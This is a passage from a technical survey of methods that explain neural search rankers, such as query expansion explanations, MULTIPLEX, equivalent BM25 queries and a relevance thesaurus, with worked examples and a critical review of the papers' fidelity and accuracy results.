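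Each explanation scores best on one test. The first perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any single feature, but it comes last on the other two tests because its top two features alone produce an output of only 1. The results differ because the features interact, not because of measurement error. The effect of removing one feature does not determine the effect of removing or keeping two.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies the claim being made and the comparisons that would test it. Their case is the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, but the same reasoning applies to rankers. MRC, for instance, is close to a test of sufficiency, since it keeps the rationale and discards the rest. To test a claim that a ranker prefers "ford" to "honda", the relevant edit is to swap the two words. Tests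 of sufficiency and comprehensiveness don't include that swap, because they only keep or delete text. Infidelity can include it, since the tester chooses the edits. In the car repair example, an explanation that gives "ford" its exact deletion effect of 0.6 has no error when the test deletes "ford". But it gives "honda" no weight, because the word isn't in the document, so its prediction is that the swap will also lower the score by 0.6. The swap actually lowers the score by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.25.

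## Explaining a whole ranking as an expanded query

Search engines have long used query expansion, which adds related words to a short query so that it matches more of the relevant documents. Researchers also use it to explain neural rankers, by finding extra words that make a simple, readable ranker put the documents in the neural ranker's order. They treat those words as the query intent, meaning the neural ranker's interpretation of the query. *Interpretability in Neural Information Retrieval* (Lyu, 2025) gives the example of the query "can you do yoga from a chair" with the extra words "poses", "guide", "home", "how", "hip", "sequence" and "learn", which suggest that the ranker favored documents with instructions. An expanded query covers the whole list and, unlike word attributions, can show that a document may rank low because it lacks a word such as "poses".

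### How Singh and Anand choose the words

Singh and Anand described this method in 2018 and published a revised paper on it in 2020. Their explanation consists of a simple ranker and at most ten words to add to the query. The simple ranker must score each document independently of the others, using only easily understood quantities such as word counts and document length. The one they chose scores a document on each query word by dividing the number of times the word occurs by the document's length, with a small adjustment for words that don't occur.

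The candidates for the extra words come from the documents that the search returned. Singh and Anand take the 1,000 words that are most frequent in those documents relative to how common they are elsewhere. They then list pairs of documents in the neural ranker's order. A top ten contains 45 such pairs. For each word *w* and each pair in which document $d_i$ ranks above $d_j$, they compute

$$P_{w,(i,j)}=s(w,d_i)-s(w,d_j)$$

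where $s$ is the credit that the simple ranker gives a document for the word. If the result is positive, the word on its own would put the two documents in the right order. These numbers form the preference matrix, which has a row for each word and a column for each pair.

Adding several words to the query amounts to adding up their rows. A set of words *T* covers a pair if the total in that pair's column is positive, and its preference coverage is the number of pairs it covers:

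$$\text{PCov}(T)=\sum_{(i,j)}\Bigl[\sum_{w\in T}P_{w,(i,j)}>0\Bigr]$$

The outer bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Finding the set with the highest coverage is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for every matrix. Singh and Anand use a greedy algorithm. It starts with no words and at each step adds the one that increases coverage most, breaking ties by the largest sum of positive entries. The result may not be the best set, because one word can cancel another's effect on a pair. In their example for the query "health hazards", "medicine" alone covers three pairs, and adding "handle" reduces the coverage to two.

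The procedure so far needs only the order of the results, but it can't choose words that count against a document. If a ranker ranks documents lower for containing "cheap", the explanation can't include "cheap" as a penalty. The greedy algorithm will instead pick words that happen to be more common in the other documents.

### Two explanations for the same order

Suppose that the query is "clean bicycle chain" and that a neural ranker puts document A above B and B above C. Each document is twenty words long and contains each query word once, so the query words don't separate them. A also contains "guide" twice and "step", "vinegar" and "rinse" once each. B contains "step" twice and "rinse" once. C contains "guide" once. One occurrence in twenty words is worth 0.05, so the preference matrix is:

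| Word | A above B | A above C | B above C |
|---|---|---|---|
| guide | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| step | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| vinegar | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| rinse | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The rows for "guide" and "step" add up to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, and so do the rows for "vinegar" and "rinse". Both sets of words reproduce the order and the differences in score exactly. But "guide" and "step" suggest that the ranker rewards documents for looking like instructions, which could be a lexical shortcut, while "vinegar" and "rinse" suggest that it recognises a way to clean a chain.

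The greedy algorithm picks "guide" and "step". Each of the four words covers two pairs by itself, but the positive entries for "guide" and "step" add up to 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the others. Once the algorithm has chosen "guide" or "step", only adding the other brings the coverage to three pairs. If the ranker rewards "vinegar" and "rinse" and ignores "guide" and "step", this explanation has perfect fidelity but zero accuracy.

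A top ten has more pairs to satisfy, but there are far more words to choose from. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten words from 1,000 candidates, and only 3.6 million ways to order ten documents. Ignoring ties, more than 10¹⁶ sets of words lead to each order on average. Finding a set that reproduces the top ten is therefore weak evidence that the ranker uses those words.

Documents from further down the ranking can help expose misleading expansion words. Suppose document D, a list of repair manuals that the ranker placed near the bottom, is also twenty words long and contains each query word once, "guide" three times and "step" twice. Adding "guide" and "step" to the query gives D an extra 0.25 and A an extra 0.15, so the simple ranker wrongly puts D first. Adding "vinegar" and "rinse" instead gives A an extra 0.10 and D nothing, so A ranks first. Singh and Anand sample up to 2,500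 pairs that include lower-ranked documents to get more chances to detect misleading words.

If the ranker outputs scores, the method can also test the candidate words directly. It first replaces each word in a sample of documents with a token the ranker doesn't know, which preserves document length. It keeps the 500 words whose replacement lowers the score most on average. It then inserts each remaining word into documents that lack it and keeps the 250 that raise the score most. In the example, replacing "guide" in document A would leave the score unchanged, so the word would probably be eliminated. But because the filter keeps a fixed number of words, some with very small effects can survive.

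### Near-perfect imitation with the wrong words

Singh and Anand tested their method on rankers that expand the query themselves, so they knew which added words the explanation should recover. One, RM3-10, finds ten characteristic words in the top ten documents of an initial search, adds them to the query and ranks the documents again. RM3-20 does the same with the top twenty documents. Another, EMB, adds the ten words whose vectors are closest to the average vector of the query's words, provided they occur in the top ten documents.

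The test used up to 300 queries on a collection of web pages called ClueWeb09. Accuracy was the share of the explanation's words that were among the ranker's own expansion words. Singh and Anand measured fidelity with Kendall's tau, over the top ten documents for local fidelity and the top 1,000 for global fidelity. The results for RM3-10, using only the order of the documents, depended heavily on which pairs went into the preference matrix:

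| Pairs in the matrix | Accuracy | Local fidelity | Global fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten only | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Random pairs | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Mostly high-ranked pairs | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Top ten, plus high-ranked documents paired with random ones | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Top ten, plus random pairs | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

A local fidelity of 0.96 means that about 44 of the 45 pairs were in the right order, yet only about one word in eight was correct. Although the list of 1,000 candidates contained 87% of the words that RM3-10 had used, the greedy algorithm passed over most of them for words that happened to fit the top ten better. Accuracy rises and local fidelity falls from each row of the table to the next, so anyone who chose the explanation that best reproduced the first page of results would have picked the least accurate one.

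For the query "atypical squamous cells", which refers to abnormal cells in a cervical smear, Singh and Anand list seven words that RM3-10 used: "atypical", "tumor", "lesion", "cell", "genotype", "spindle" and "fibroblast". The explanation based on the top ten alone was "medicine", "fibroblast", "positive", "cytoplasm", "clear", "different" and "damage". Only "fibroblast" is on RM3-10's list, but a reader would have little reason to doubt the others, since most of them could be expected in any medical text about cells. With random pairs added, the explanation became "atypical", "cell", "spindle", "genotype", "diethylstilbestrol" and "medicine", and the first four of these are on the list.

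Explanations with low local fidelity can also be inaccurate. For EMB, using only the top ten gave a local fidelity of 0.31 and an accuracy of 0.001. Global fidelity was a better guide to accuracy. Both measures put the five ways of choosing pairs in the same order for RM3-10, and in nearly the same order for EMB.

Testing candidates against the ranker's scores helped much more, raising accuracy to 0.87 for RM3-10 and 0.86 for both RM3-20 and EMB. These rankers give no credit for words outside their expanded queries, so Singh and Anand could eliminate every wrong candidate, which should have given an accuracy of 1 under their definition. The figures they report equal the share of the known words on the candidate list, so they presumably counted correct words out of ten. Even with nearly all of the right words, local fidelity for RM3-10 was only 0.58. Singh and Anand had deliberately given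 the simple ranker a different scoring formula, which ignores how common a word is in the whole collection. In this test, the right words in a slightly wrong formula reproduced the top ten much less well than mostly wrong words did.

### From simple rankers to neural ones

Singh and Anand assume that a method which correctly explains simple, well-understood rankers can also explain complex ones. But RM3 and EMB are simple rankers with an expanded query, and the explanation is also an expanded query, so there is a correct list of words to find. A cross-encoder has no such list, because a word's effect on its score can change with the rest of the text. The greedy algorithm will still return ten words for it, and its output doesn't show whether the ranker works like an expanded query.

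DESM is a somewhat harder test. From the words in the top 50 documents, Singh and Anand took those closest to the query's vector as DESM's known words. These are only a stand-in for a true answer, since any word in a document can affect DESM's score. For the same reason, replacing or inserting words can't cleanly separate right from wrong candidates. With the ranking order alone, the best accuracy was 0.32.

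With filtering, the paper reports DESM's accuracy as 0.72 in one table and 0.55 in another, under what appear to be the same settings. Its discussion uses 0.55. The 0.72 may have ended up in the accuracy column by mistake, because it is also the share of known words that remained among the candidates after filtering. For "atypical squamous cells", the filtered explanation was "brain", "fibroblast", "skull", "cell", "tissue", "cellular" and "carcinoma". Four of these are among the seven known words the paper lists.

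If 0.55 is correct, filtering improved accuracy by 0.23, while local fidelity fell from 0.28 to 0.19 and global fidelity from 0.38 to 0.37. An investigator without the list of known words would have seen only the fidelity figures and might have concluded that filtering had made the explanations slightly worse. Singh and Anand had no such list for DRMM. They inspected its explanations by eye and interpreted some of the words as traces of its training data.

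Anand and colleagues write that, among studies that explain relevance with generated text, only Singh and Anand evaluated faithfulness, because their simple ranker had to mimic the neural one closely. Lyu gives the usual argument for relying on this kind of fidelity test, which is that an explanation containing the complete and necessary reasons for a ranking should be able to reproduce it. But terms can also reproduce a ranking without being a reason for it, as "guide" and "step" did with the chain documents.

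### MULTIPLEX

A simple ranker that only counts words can't recognise synonyms, which limits how well it can imitate a neural ranker. *Listwise Explanations for Ranking Models Using Multiple Explainers* (Lyu and Anand, 2023) therefore combines three simple rankers in a method called MULTIPLEX. One counts words. Another gives less weight to words in later paragraphs, so an occurrence in the third paragraph counts a third as much as one in the first. The last averages the similarity between the GloVe vectors of each query word and each document word. GloVe gives a word the same vector in every context.

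Each simple ranker has its own preference matrix, and MULTIPLEX looks for one set of words that works across all of them. The three rankers' scores have very different ranges, so MULTIPLEX compresses each column total to a number between −1 and 1 before adding them. During the search, a word can be partly included, with a weight between 0 and 1. This replaces a long series of yes-or-no choices with a smooth problem that standard optimisation software can handle. A penalty on the weights keeps the list of words short.

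Lyu and Anand tested the method on a BERT cross-encoder, on DPR (the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues) and on DRMM. They used 40 queries from ClueWeb09 and 40 for MS MARCO passages, and tried to explain the top 100 results. Fidelity was the share of document pairs in the right order. The table gives the ClueWeb09 result first and the MS MARCO result second:

| Method | BERT | DPR | DRMM |
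|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Anand's method | 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.57 / 0.53 |
| Three simple rankers, query words only | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.80 |
| MULTIPLEX | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.85 |

Singh and Anand's method did little better here than the 0.5 expected from random guessing, although Lyu and Anand ran it with 200 candidate words and 500 pairs, fewer than in the original tests. They report that MULTIPLEX improved on competing methods by 37% to 54%. But the comparison favors MULTIPLEX, because it counts a pair as explained if any one of its three simple rankers orders the pair correctly, while Singh and Anand's method has only one ranker. Under this rule, a ranker combined with its exact reverse would explain every pair, and three independent random rankers would explain 1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5% of them. The rankers in MULTIPLEX share the same query,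 so they tend to agree more often than random rankers and would explain fewer pairs by chance. Lyu and Anand do not report how MULTIPLEX would score with randomly chosen words.

A fairer baseline is the same three rankers given only the original query. They already reach 0.80 to 0.82, so the extra words add only 5 to 7 percentage points. Lyu and Anand conclude that the choice of simple rankers, especially the one based on similarity, matters more than the extra words. But readers interpret the extra words as the query intent, so high fidelity for the combination of rankers and words is poor support for any particular word on the list.

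Lyu and Anand also report a version of fidelity that leaves out pairs that the neural ranker scored nearly equally. On ClueWeb09, this raises BERT's fidelity from 0.88 to 0.97. Leaving out near-ties makes sense if small score differences are mostly noise. But it could also hide a small, consistent preference, such as the 0.1 difference between "ford" and "honda" in the car repair example, because the cut-off for BERT was a difference of 2.

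Using word vectors also makes the explanation harder to interpret. If "nurse" is one of the extra words, the ranker based on similarity may give a high score to a document that contains "doctor" but never mentions a nurse. Car brands appear in similar contexts and probably have similar vectors, so "ford" on the list might stand for cars in general. These explanations are more useful for showing broad differences in meaning. For the query "keyboard review", BERT ranked a page about musical keyboards above a page about computer keyboards, while DPR ranked the computer page higher. The extra words for the two rankers reflected this difference.

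Lyu and Anand didn't measure accuracy, and they acknowledge that fidelity may not reflect a model's real logic. In one test on the neural rankers themselves, they added the words from each explanation to a document that ranked at or near the bottom and measured how far it rose. The words from MULTIPLEX raised documents the most. This is better evidence than fidelity that the rankers respond to the words, but Lyu and Anand added all the words at once, so one or two of them might be responsible for the whole rise. They also noticed that "Wikipedia" appeared in the explanations for many different queries and suggested that such words could reveal spurious correlations. They left a systematic search for these to future work.

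### Explain like I am BM25

MULTIPLEX reorders documents from the neural ranker's top 100. In *Explain like I am BM25*, Llordes, Ganguly and colleagues (2023) set a harder task. They look for an "equivalent query" for which BM25, searching the entire collection, returns the same top ten passages as the neural ranker. The equivalent query doesn't have to contain the original query's words.

The search for an equivalent query starts with an empty one. At each step the algorithm tries up to 30 changes, each adding or removing a word. It takes the words to add from the neural ranker's top ten passages, favouring those that RM3 would weight highly. When removing words, it favours common ones. It runs each new query through BM25 and continues from whichever query has produced the best match so far, so unlike a greedy search, it can go back to an earlier query.

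Llordes and colleagues explained five neural rankers on MS MARCO with questions from a public evaluation held in 2019. One measure of fidelity was the Jaccard index, the number of passages that two lists share divided by the number of different passages in both. Another was rank-biased overlap (RBO), which also takes order into account and gives most weight to the top of the list. For MonoT5, the results were:

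| Query given to BM25 | Jaccard | RBO |
|---|---|---|
| Original query | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Query expanded with RM3 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Greedy search | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Equivalent query | 0.53 | 0.52 |

A Jaccard index of 0.53 corresponds to about seven shared passages out of ten, and 0.18 to about three. The other four rankers had similar results, with a Jaccard index between 0.50 and 0.52 and an RBO between 0.49 and 0.50. Equivalent queries also improved BM25's search results. Its NDCG rose from 0.46 with the original queries to 0.66 with the equivalent queries for MonoT5, whose own NDCG was 0.73. This improvement is to be expected even if the words in the equivalent queries have nothing to do with how MonoT5 works, because they come from passages that MonoT5 ranked highly. Most of those passages are probably relevant, and words from relevant passages help BM25 find other relevant passages.

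For the question "what is durable medical equipment consist of", the equivalent query for MonoT5 was "medic consist equip item patient" (the system shortens words to their stems). With this query, BM25 returned the same ten passages as MonoT5, a perfect Jaccard index, and Llordes and colleagues call the query an effective explanation of what the terms mean to MonoT5. But its RBO was only 0.21, well below the average of 0.52, so BM25 must have put the passages in a very different order. The query is therefore a poor explanation of why one of these passages outranks another.

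Llordes and colleagues did not check the words against known ones, so the accuracy of equivalent queries is unknown. They also do not report whether repeating the search, which involves random choices, produces the same words. In their leading example, "what is the most popular food in switzerland", the equivalent query for MonoT5 was "dish food includ serv switzerland vacherin", and for a different ranker it was "appenzel food german meat neighbor popular". Vacherin and Appenzeller are Swiss cheeses. They take the difference as a sign that the rankers use different concepts and terms, but some of it could come from the random choices in the search.

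A cheese may also appear because BM25 gives more weight to rare words, which makes a name that occurs in only a few passages an efficient way to retrieve one of them. "Vacherin" could then be on the list because it helps BM25 retrieve a passage that MonoT5 ranked highly for other reasons. The missing words are just as ambiguous. MonoT5's equivalent query leaves out "popular", but that word in the question may still affect MonoT5's ranking.

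## A list of word pairs for the whole ranker

An expanded query explains the results of one search but gives little idea of how the ranker will treat other searches. One way to get a global explanation is to pool local explanations from many queries. Kim and colleagues tried this with the method of Llordes and colleagues, using 400,000 MS MARCO training queries and the ten passages that a cross-encoder ranked highest for each. The main obstacle is that this method lists words for the query as a whole. If "ford" and "price" appear in the explanation for "car repair cost", "ford" still has to be matched with "car" and "price" with "cost". Kim and colleagues used the cross-encoder to match the words, giving it each query word as a complete query and each explanation word as a complete document.

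When Kim and colleagues added the pooled word pairs to BM25, its results hardly changed: NDCG went from 0.516 to 0.518 on one set of test queries and from 0.503 to 0.501 on another. The pairing step may be partly responsible, because, as they point out, a cross-encoder can't sensibly judge isolated words. Given the query "Who is Plato" and the one-word document "Plato", it would probably predict that the document is not relevant, since one word gives the searcher no information.

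Their own solution is a relevance thesaurus. Each entry consists of a query word, a document word and a score between 0 and 1 for how well the second matches the first. The pair "car" and "vehicle" scores 0.68, and "injury" and "wound" scores 0.24. Kim and colleagues assume that a score applies in every query and document, so they leave out matches that depend on context. A dissertation that covers the same work, *Extracting Token-Level Semantic Matching in Text-Pair Classification Tasks* (Kim, 2024), gives the example of the query "prime number definition". In a passage that begins "A prime number is", the best match for "definition" could be "is", but that word is too common to show that a passage contains a definition.

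### A helper model for scoring two words

Kim and colleagues wanted scores for 10,000 common query words paired with 100,000 common document words. Those billion pairs were too many to adjust one by one, so they trained a helper model called PaRM (Partial Relevance Model), a BERT network that scores fragments of queries and documents. The training has two phases.

In the first phase, PaRM learns to imitate the cross-encoder from pieces of text. In the paper's example, the query is "who is Plato" and the document is "Plato was a Greek philosopher". The procedure splits the query into "who is" and "Plato", with a blank in place of the missing part, and pairs each piece with a copy of the document in which blanks replace some of the words. "Who is" goes with a copy that lacks "Plato", and "Plato" goes with a copy that lacks "philosopher". Each copy keeps the words that the cross-encoder's attention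 weights link most strongly to that piece of the query. These weights measure how much each word's vector draws on the others. The number of blanks is random, so PaRM is occasionally trained on very short fragments.

PaRM scores both pairs, and the sum $S$ is its score for the whole query and document. For a relevant passage $d^+$ and a non-relevant passage $d^-$, training minimises

$$L_1=\Bigl(\bigl[S(q,d^+)-S(q,d^-)\bigr]-\bigl[R(q,d^+)-R(q,d^-)\bigr]\Bigr)^2$$

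where $R$ is the cross-encoder's score. If the cross-encoder puts the first passage 7 points above the second, PaRM's two sums should also differ by 7.

After this phase PaRM can score a pair of single words, but its scores have no fixed range, so no cut-off would separate good matches from bad ones. The second phase puts them on a scale from 0 to 1 by using them inside BM25. The procedure picks a query word that is missing from a passage and finds the passage word that PaRM, as trained so far, considers the best match. BM25 then uses PaRM's new score for the pair in place of the missing word's count. Writing $S_B$ for the resulting BM25 score, training minimises

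$$L_2=\max\bigl(0,\;1-S_B(q,d^+)+S_B(q,d^-)\bigr)$$

This loss is zero once the relevant passage leads by at least one point. The score for "vehicle" goes up if it tends to stand in for "car" in relevant passages, and goes down if it does so mostly in non-relevant ones. Kim and colleagues stopped using the cross-encoder's scores in $L_2$ because their range is hard to match with that of BM25 scores.

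Each phase took less than ten hours on four graphics processors. Scoring the billion pairs took about 700 processor-hours. Kim and colleagues kept the pairs that scored above 0.1, which left 553,864, or about 55 for each query word.

### How "vehicle" earns credit for "car"

To turn the thesaurus into a surrogate for the ranker, Kim and colleagues built it into BM25 and called the result BM25T. The credit for a query word *t* is

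$$\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f+K}$$

IDF is the word's rarity weight, *K* is BM25's usual length correction, and the factor $k_1+1$ does not affect the order of the results. If the document contains the query word, *f* is the number of times it occurs, as in ordinary BM25. Otherwise, *f* is the highest thesaurus score between the query word and any word in the document.

Suppose the document is of average length and "car" has a rarity weight of 4.595. With the settings that Kim and colleagues used, $k_1=0.9$ and $b=0.4$, *K* is 0.9. A document without "car" that mentions a vehicle gets 4.595 × 0.68 × 1.9/(0.68 + 0.9) = 3.76. Other documents compare as follows:

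| Best match for "car" in the document | *f* | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| "car", once | 1 | 4.60 |
| "vehicle" | 0.68 | 3.76 |
| "ford" | 0.389 | 2.63 |
| "honda" | 0.279 | 2.07 |
| no match | 0 | 0 |

Since PaRM's scores can't exceed 1, a related word never counts for more than one occurrence of the query word itself. The scores can't be negative either, so the thesaurus can't show that a ranker penalises a word.

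BM25T counts only the best match for each query word. A page that mentions "ford" gets 0.57 more than an otherwise identical page that mentions "honda", but if both pages also contain "vehicle", both get 3.76. If both contain "car", BM25T doesn't use the thesaurus for that query word. The surrogate therefore predicts a difference between brands only for pages without a better match for "car".

### How much of the ranker's behaviour it reproduces

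The thesaurus improves BM25's ranking, but the cross-encoder is still far better. The first two columns of figures show NDCG on public evaluations from 2019 (43 queries) and 2020 (53 queries). The last column shows the official MS MARCO measure on 1,000 development queries, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Ranker | 2019 | 2020 | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.516 | 0.503 | 0.160 |
| BM25 with thesaurus | 0.550 | 0.546 | 0.180 |
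| Cross-encoder | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.375 |

The thesaurus closed about 14% of the gap in the first column, 18% in the second and 9% in the third. It gave similar gains with query likelihood, an older word-counting formula, though Kim and colleagues had not tuned it for that formula.

Results were mixed on twelve other collections, such as scientific papers and questions about finance. Kim and colleagues found statistically significant differences between BM25 and BM25T on eight of them and write that BM25T was better on seven, but their table of results shows it significantly ahead on four and significantly behind on the other four. Some of these losses are encouraging for BM25T as an explanation, because a surrogate is more useful if it reproduces the ranker's failures as well as its successes. On Touché-2020, a collection of arguments on controversial questions, NDCG fell from 0.499 to 0.337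 with the thesaurus, and the cross-encoder scored only 0.272.

Kim and colleagues measured fidelity directly with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. For each of the 1,000 development queries, they compared the surrogate's scores with the cross-encoder's on BM25's top 1,000 passages. The average correlation was 0.484 for BM25 and 0.580 for BM25T. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line fit explains, so the thesaurus raises that share from roughly 23% to 34%, leaving about two thirds unexplained. The share of passage pairs that the surrogate put in the same order as the cross-encoder rose from 63% to 67%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

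The surrogate ignores word order and the rest of the sentence, and it allows only one substitute for each missing query word. These simplifications presumably cause some of the unexplained variation, and a longer list of word pairs would not remove that part.

### A description of the ranker or of its training data?

Kim and colleagues argue that training PaRM on the cross-encoder's predictions ensures that the thesaurus is faithful to the cross-encoder, but this applies only to the first phase. The second phase, which sets the final scores, learns from the relevance labels in MS MARCO. If passages about Fords were marked relevant to car queries more often than passages about Hondas, PaRM could learn a higher score for "ford" even if the cross-encoder treated both brands alike. The cross-encoder still has some influence, because the second phase starts with the network from the first phase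 and uses that network to choose which words to pair.

The gain in fidelity doesn't show whether the thesaurus reflects the cross-encoder or the labels, because the two agree on most synonyms. Any thesaurus that matches "car" with "vehicle" will bring BM25 closer to a good ranker. The fit also isn't specific to the cross-encoder that trained PaRM. BM25T's correlation with SPLADE v2 was 0.583, slightly higher than with the cross-encoder. SPLADE v2 and the cross-encoder may rank similarly because SPLADE v2 was trained on cross-encoder scores, or because both were trained on MS MARCO. Building a second thesaurus with the same labels but a different ranker in the first phase would help, since any entries that changed would reflect the rankers. Kim and colleagues don't report such a test.

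Instead, they looked through the thesaurus for surprising entries and tested three patterns on the rankers. These swap tests provide evidence about the rankers that the thesaurus alone can't.

The three patterns are not typical of the most influential entries. Kim lists the 100 most influential pairs, measuring influence as the thesaurus score multiplied by the query word's rarity weight and by how often each word occurs in the collection. Most are unsurprising, such as "cost" and "price" (0.72), "weather" and "temperature" (0.87) and "long" and "days" (0.85). None includes a car brand, a year or a word with a stray letter. The list also pairs "definition", "meaning" and "define" with "noun", probably because dictionary entries label words as nouns. A ranker that rewarded "noun" for such queries could favour dictionary entries that define the wrong word, but Kim does not report testing this.

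### A stray final "a"

About 7% of the pairs in the thesaurus, or nearly 39,000, match a query word with the same word plus a final "a" or "â". The pair "course" and "courseâ" has a score of 0.78. These pairs arise because a mistake in the preparation of MS MARCO turned many apostrophes and dashes into "â". BERT's text processing then removes the accent, so a ranker trained on these passages can learn to treat a final "a" as a damaged punctuation mark. The thesaurus also gives a score of 0.50 to the unrelated words "cud", the food that a cow brings back up to chew, and "cuda", Nvidia's computing platform.

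To test the pattern, Kim and colleagues took 500 relevant query-passage pairs that shared a word. The shared word had to be a noun that occurred only once in the passage. They added each letter from "a" to "z" to the word in turn and recorded the change in score. On average, the cross-encoder's score fell sharply for every letter except "a", which raised it slightly. The difference between "a" and every other letter was significant at the 1% level.

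This is convincing evidence of a learned quirk, because the 25 other letters show what normally happens when someone misspells a matching word, and the 500 pairs cover many subjects. The same pattern appeared in SPLADE and in a version of the dense retriever Contriever trained on MS MARCO, but not in the original Contriever. It was also absent from TAS-B, another dense retriever, even though TAS-B was trained on MS MARCO. Kim has no clear explanation but guesses that TAS-B's developers may have used a cleaned copy of the passages.

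The test doesn't show how often the quirk makes search results worse. All 500 passages were relevant, so ignoring the extra letter did no harm. To show that the ranker treats CUDA as a match for cud, a tester would need to have it score passages about computing for queries about cows.

### Car brands

For the query word "car", thesaurus scores vary widely between brands. Volkswagen scores highest at 0.429, followed by Ferrari at 0.410. Toyota scores 0.350, Nissan 0.205 and Jeep 0.159. Mazda's 0.094 is below the cut-off of 0.1, so the published table includes a pair that should not be in the thesaurus.

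To test whether rankers share these preferences, Kim and colleagues took MS MARCO training queries that contain "car" but no brand. They looked for passages that the cross-encoder classified as relevant, that mentioned exactly one brand, and that would make equal sense with any other brand. To check this last condition, they removed passages that named a car model, asked ChatGPT whether the remaining ones contained brand-specific information with the brand name hidden, and then reviewed them by hand. This left 382 query-passage pairs. They put each of 29 brands into every passage, scored the 11,078 resulting texts with the rankers, and averaged the scores for each brand.

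The correlation between these averages and the thesaurus scores was 0.282 for the cross-encoder. Kim and colleagues conclude that the thesaurus can identify possible biases in rankers. With 29 brands, however, a correlation must reach about 0.37 to be significant at the usual 5% level, or about 0.31 in a more lenient test that counts only positive correlations. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.09 to 0.59, so the result is compatible with no relationship. The correlations for SPLADE v2 (0.413) and the original Contriever (0.419) exceed the 0.37 threshold, TAS-B's (0.367) is right at it, and the one for Contriever with MS MARCO training (0.200) is well below it. The ranker the thesaurus was made from is among those it predicts least well, which counts against it as an explanation.

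The cross-encoder could strongly prefer some brands and still show a correlation close to zero, if its order of preference were unrelated to the thesaurus. A high correlation could come from very small preferences, because a correlation is the same whether the brands differ by two points or by a thousandth of a point. The 11,078 scores are enough to check whether the cross-encoder prefers some brands and by how much. Kim and colleagues could have reported how far apart the highest and lowest brands were in a typical passage, and how often one beat the other, but they give only the correlations.

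The test also goes beyond what the surrogate predicts. BM25T predicts no brand difference in passages that already contain "car", and passages relevant to queries about cars probably often do. Kim and colleagues don't report how many of the 382 contained the word. Correlating the rankers' averages with the raw thesaurus scores tests whether the order of the brands also holds in passages that contain "car".

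Kim and colleagues caution that the bias may rarely change a real ranking, because real documents differ in many ways besides the brand and those differences may affect the score much more. They also note that a preference can be useful. "Ford" may be a person's name, so by itself it is weaker evidence that a page is about cars than an unambiguous brand name would be. Ambiguity can't explain the whole list, since Mazda and Lexus are hardly ambiguous and still have low scores. It also can't justify a difference between brands in the 382 passages, where the rest of the text already makes the subject clear.

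### Years after "when"

The thesaurus links "when" to most years, but much more weakly to those around 2015, when Microsoft was assembling MS MARCO. The score is 0.22 for "1791", 0.11 for "2010" and 0.01 for "2015", which is below the cut-off. Kim and colleagues suggest that people asking when something happened usually expect a more specific answer than the current year. If so, this pattern would suit the original data but cause errors later, because a ranker would keep marking down 2015 instead of the new current year.

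The test used one query, "when did North Carolina join IFTA", which is about an agreement on fuel taxes. The document consisted of a year followed by "North Carolina join IFTA". Kim and colleagues compared each ranker's scores for different years with the thesaurus scores for "when". The correlation was 0.746 for the cross-encoder, 0.484 for TAS-B and 0.224 for SPLADE v2.

The figure for the cross-encoder is high, but it comes from one query, so it can't support a general claim about "when". The ranker may score some years higher because they suit this particular event, not because it prefers them for all events. Neighbouring years also tend to get similar scores. The published graph runs from 2000 to 2024, and if the correlation covers the same range, it rests on far less evidence than 25 independent points. The document also isn't a proper sentence, so the ranker may score it differently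 from the passages it was trained on. Repeating the test with a few hundred questions and ordinary sentences would have taken little effort, as the brand test shows.

### Global explanations without a word list

Researchers have also tried to explain whole rankers in terms other than word pairs. *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025) takes the parts of its surrogate from inside the network, a twelve-layer MiniLM cross-encoder. This may be the same model that Kim and colleagues explained. Their paper names the six-layer version but links to the twelve-layer one.

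Each layer of such a network contains several attention heads, each with its own attention weights. Lu and colleagues identified 13 heads in which words attend strongly to copies of themselves and more weakly to words with similar meanings. The total attention from a query word to the document works as a soft count, in which "Toronto" can contribute a little to the count for "Quebec". They also found a direction for word rarity in the network's table of word vectors, whose values correlate at −0.71 with the rarity weights in MS MARCO. Their surrogate is a linear formula that combines the soft count, the rarity value and their product for each query word.

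Across twelve collections, the surrogate's median correlation with the cross-encoder's scores was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for BM25. This is higher than the relevance thesaurus's 0.580, but the tests were quite different. Lu and colleagues used only BM25's top ten documents for each query and fitted a separate formula for each query length. Their correlation also appears to combine documents from many queries, so it rises if the surrogate correctly predicts which queries receive higher scores overall. Most importantly, their surrogate needs attention values from the cross-encoder, so users have to run the ranker to find out how it treats "ford" in a query about cars, while they can look up that word pair in the thesaurus.

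Despite the high correlation, the surrogate ranked poorly. Its average NDCG was 0.451, compared with 0.510 for the cross-encoder and 0.527 for BM25. Lu and colleagues suggest that the missing behaviour could come from non-linear effects, parts of the network they did not examine, or world knowledge the model acquired before it learned to rank.

An account of one cross-encoder may not apply to another. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) compared MiniLM with a base and a large version of monoBERT. In general, attention heads in the early and middle layers matched identical words, and heads in the last layers matched words with related meanings in context. But to turn these matches into a score, the two monoBERT models relied on signs that a passage was relevant, while MiniLM seemed to rely on signs that it was not.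 If that is right, a thesaurus that can only add credit for matching words is an especially poor way to explain MiniLM, the kind of ranker Kim and colleagues used it on.

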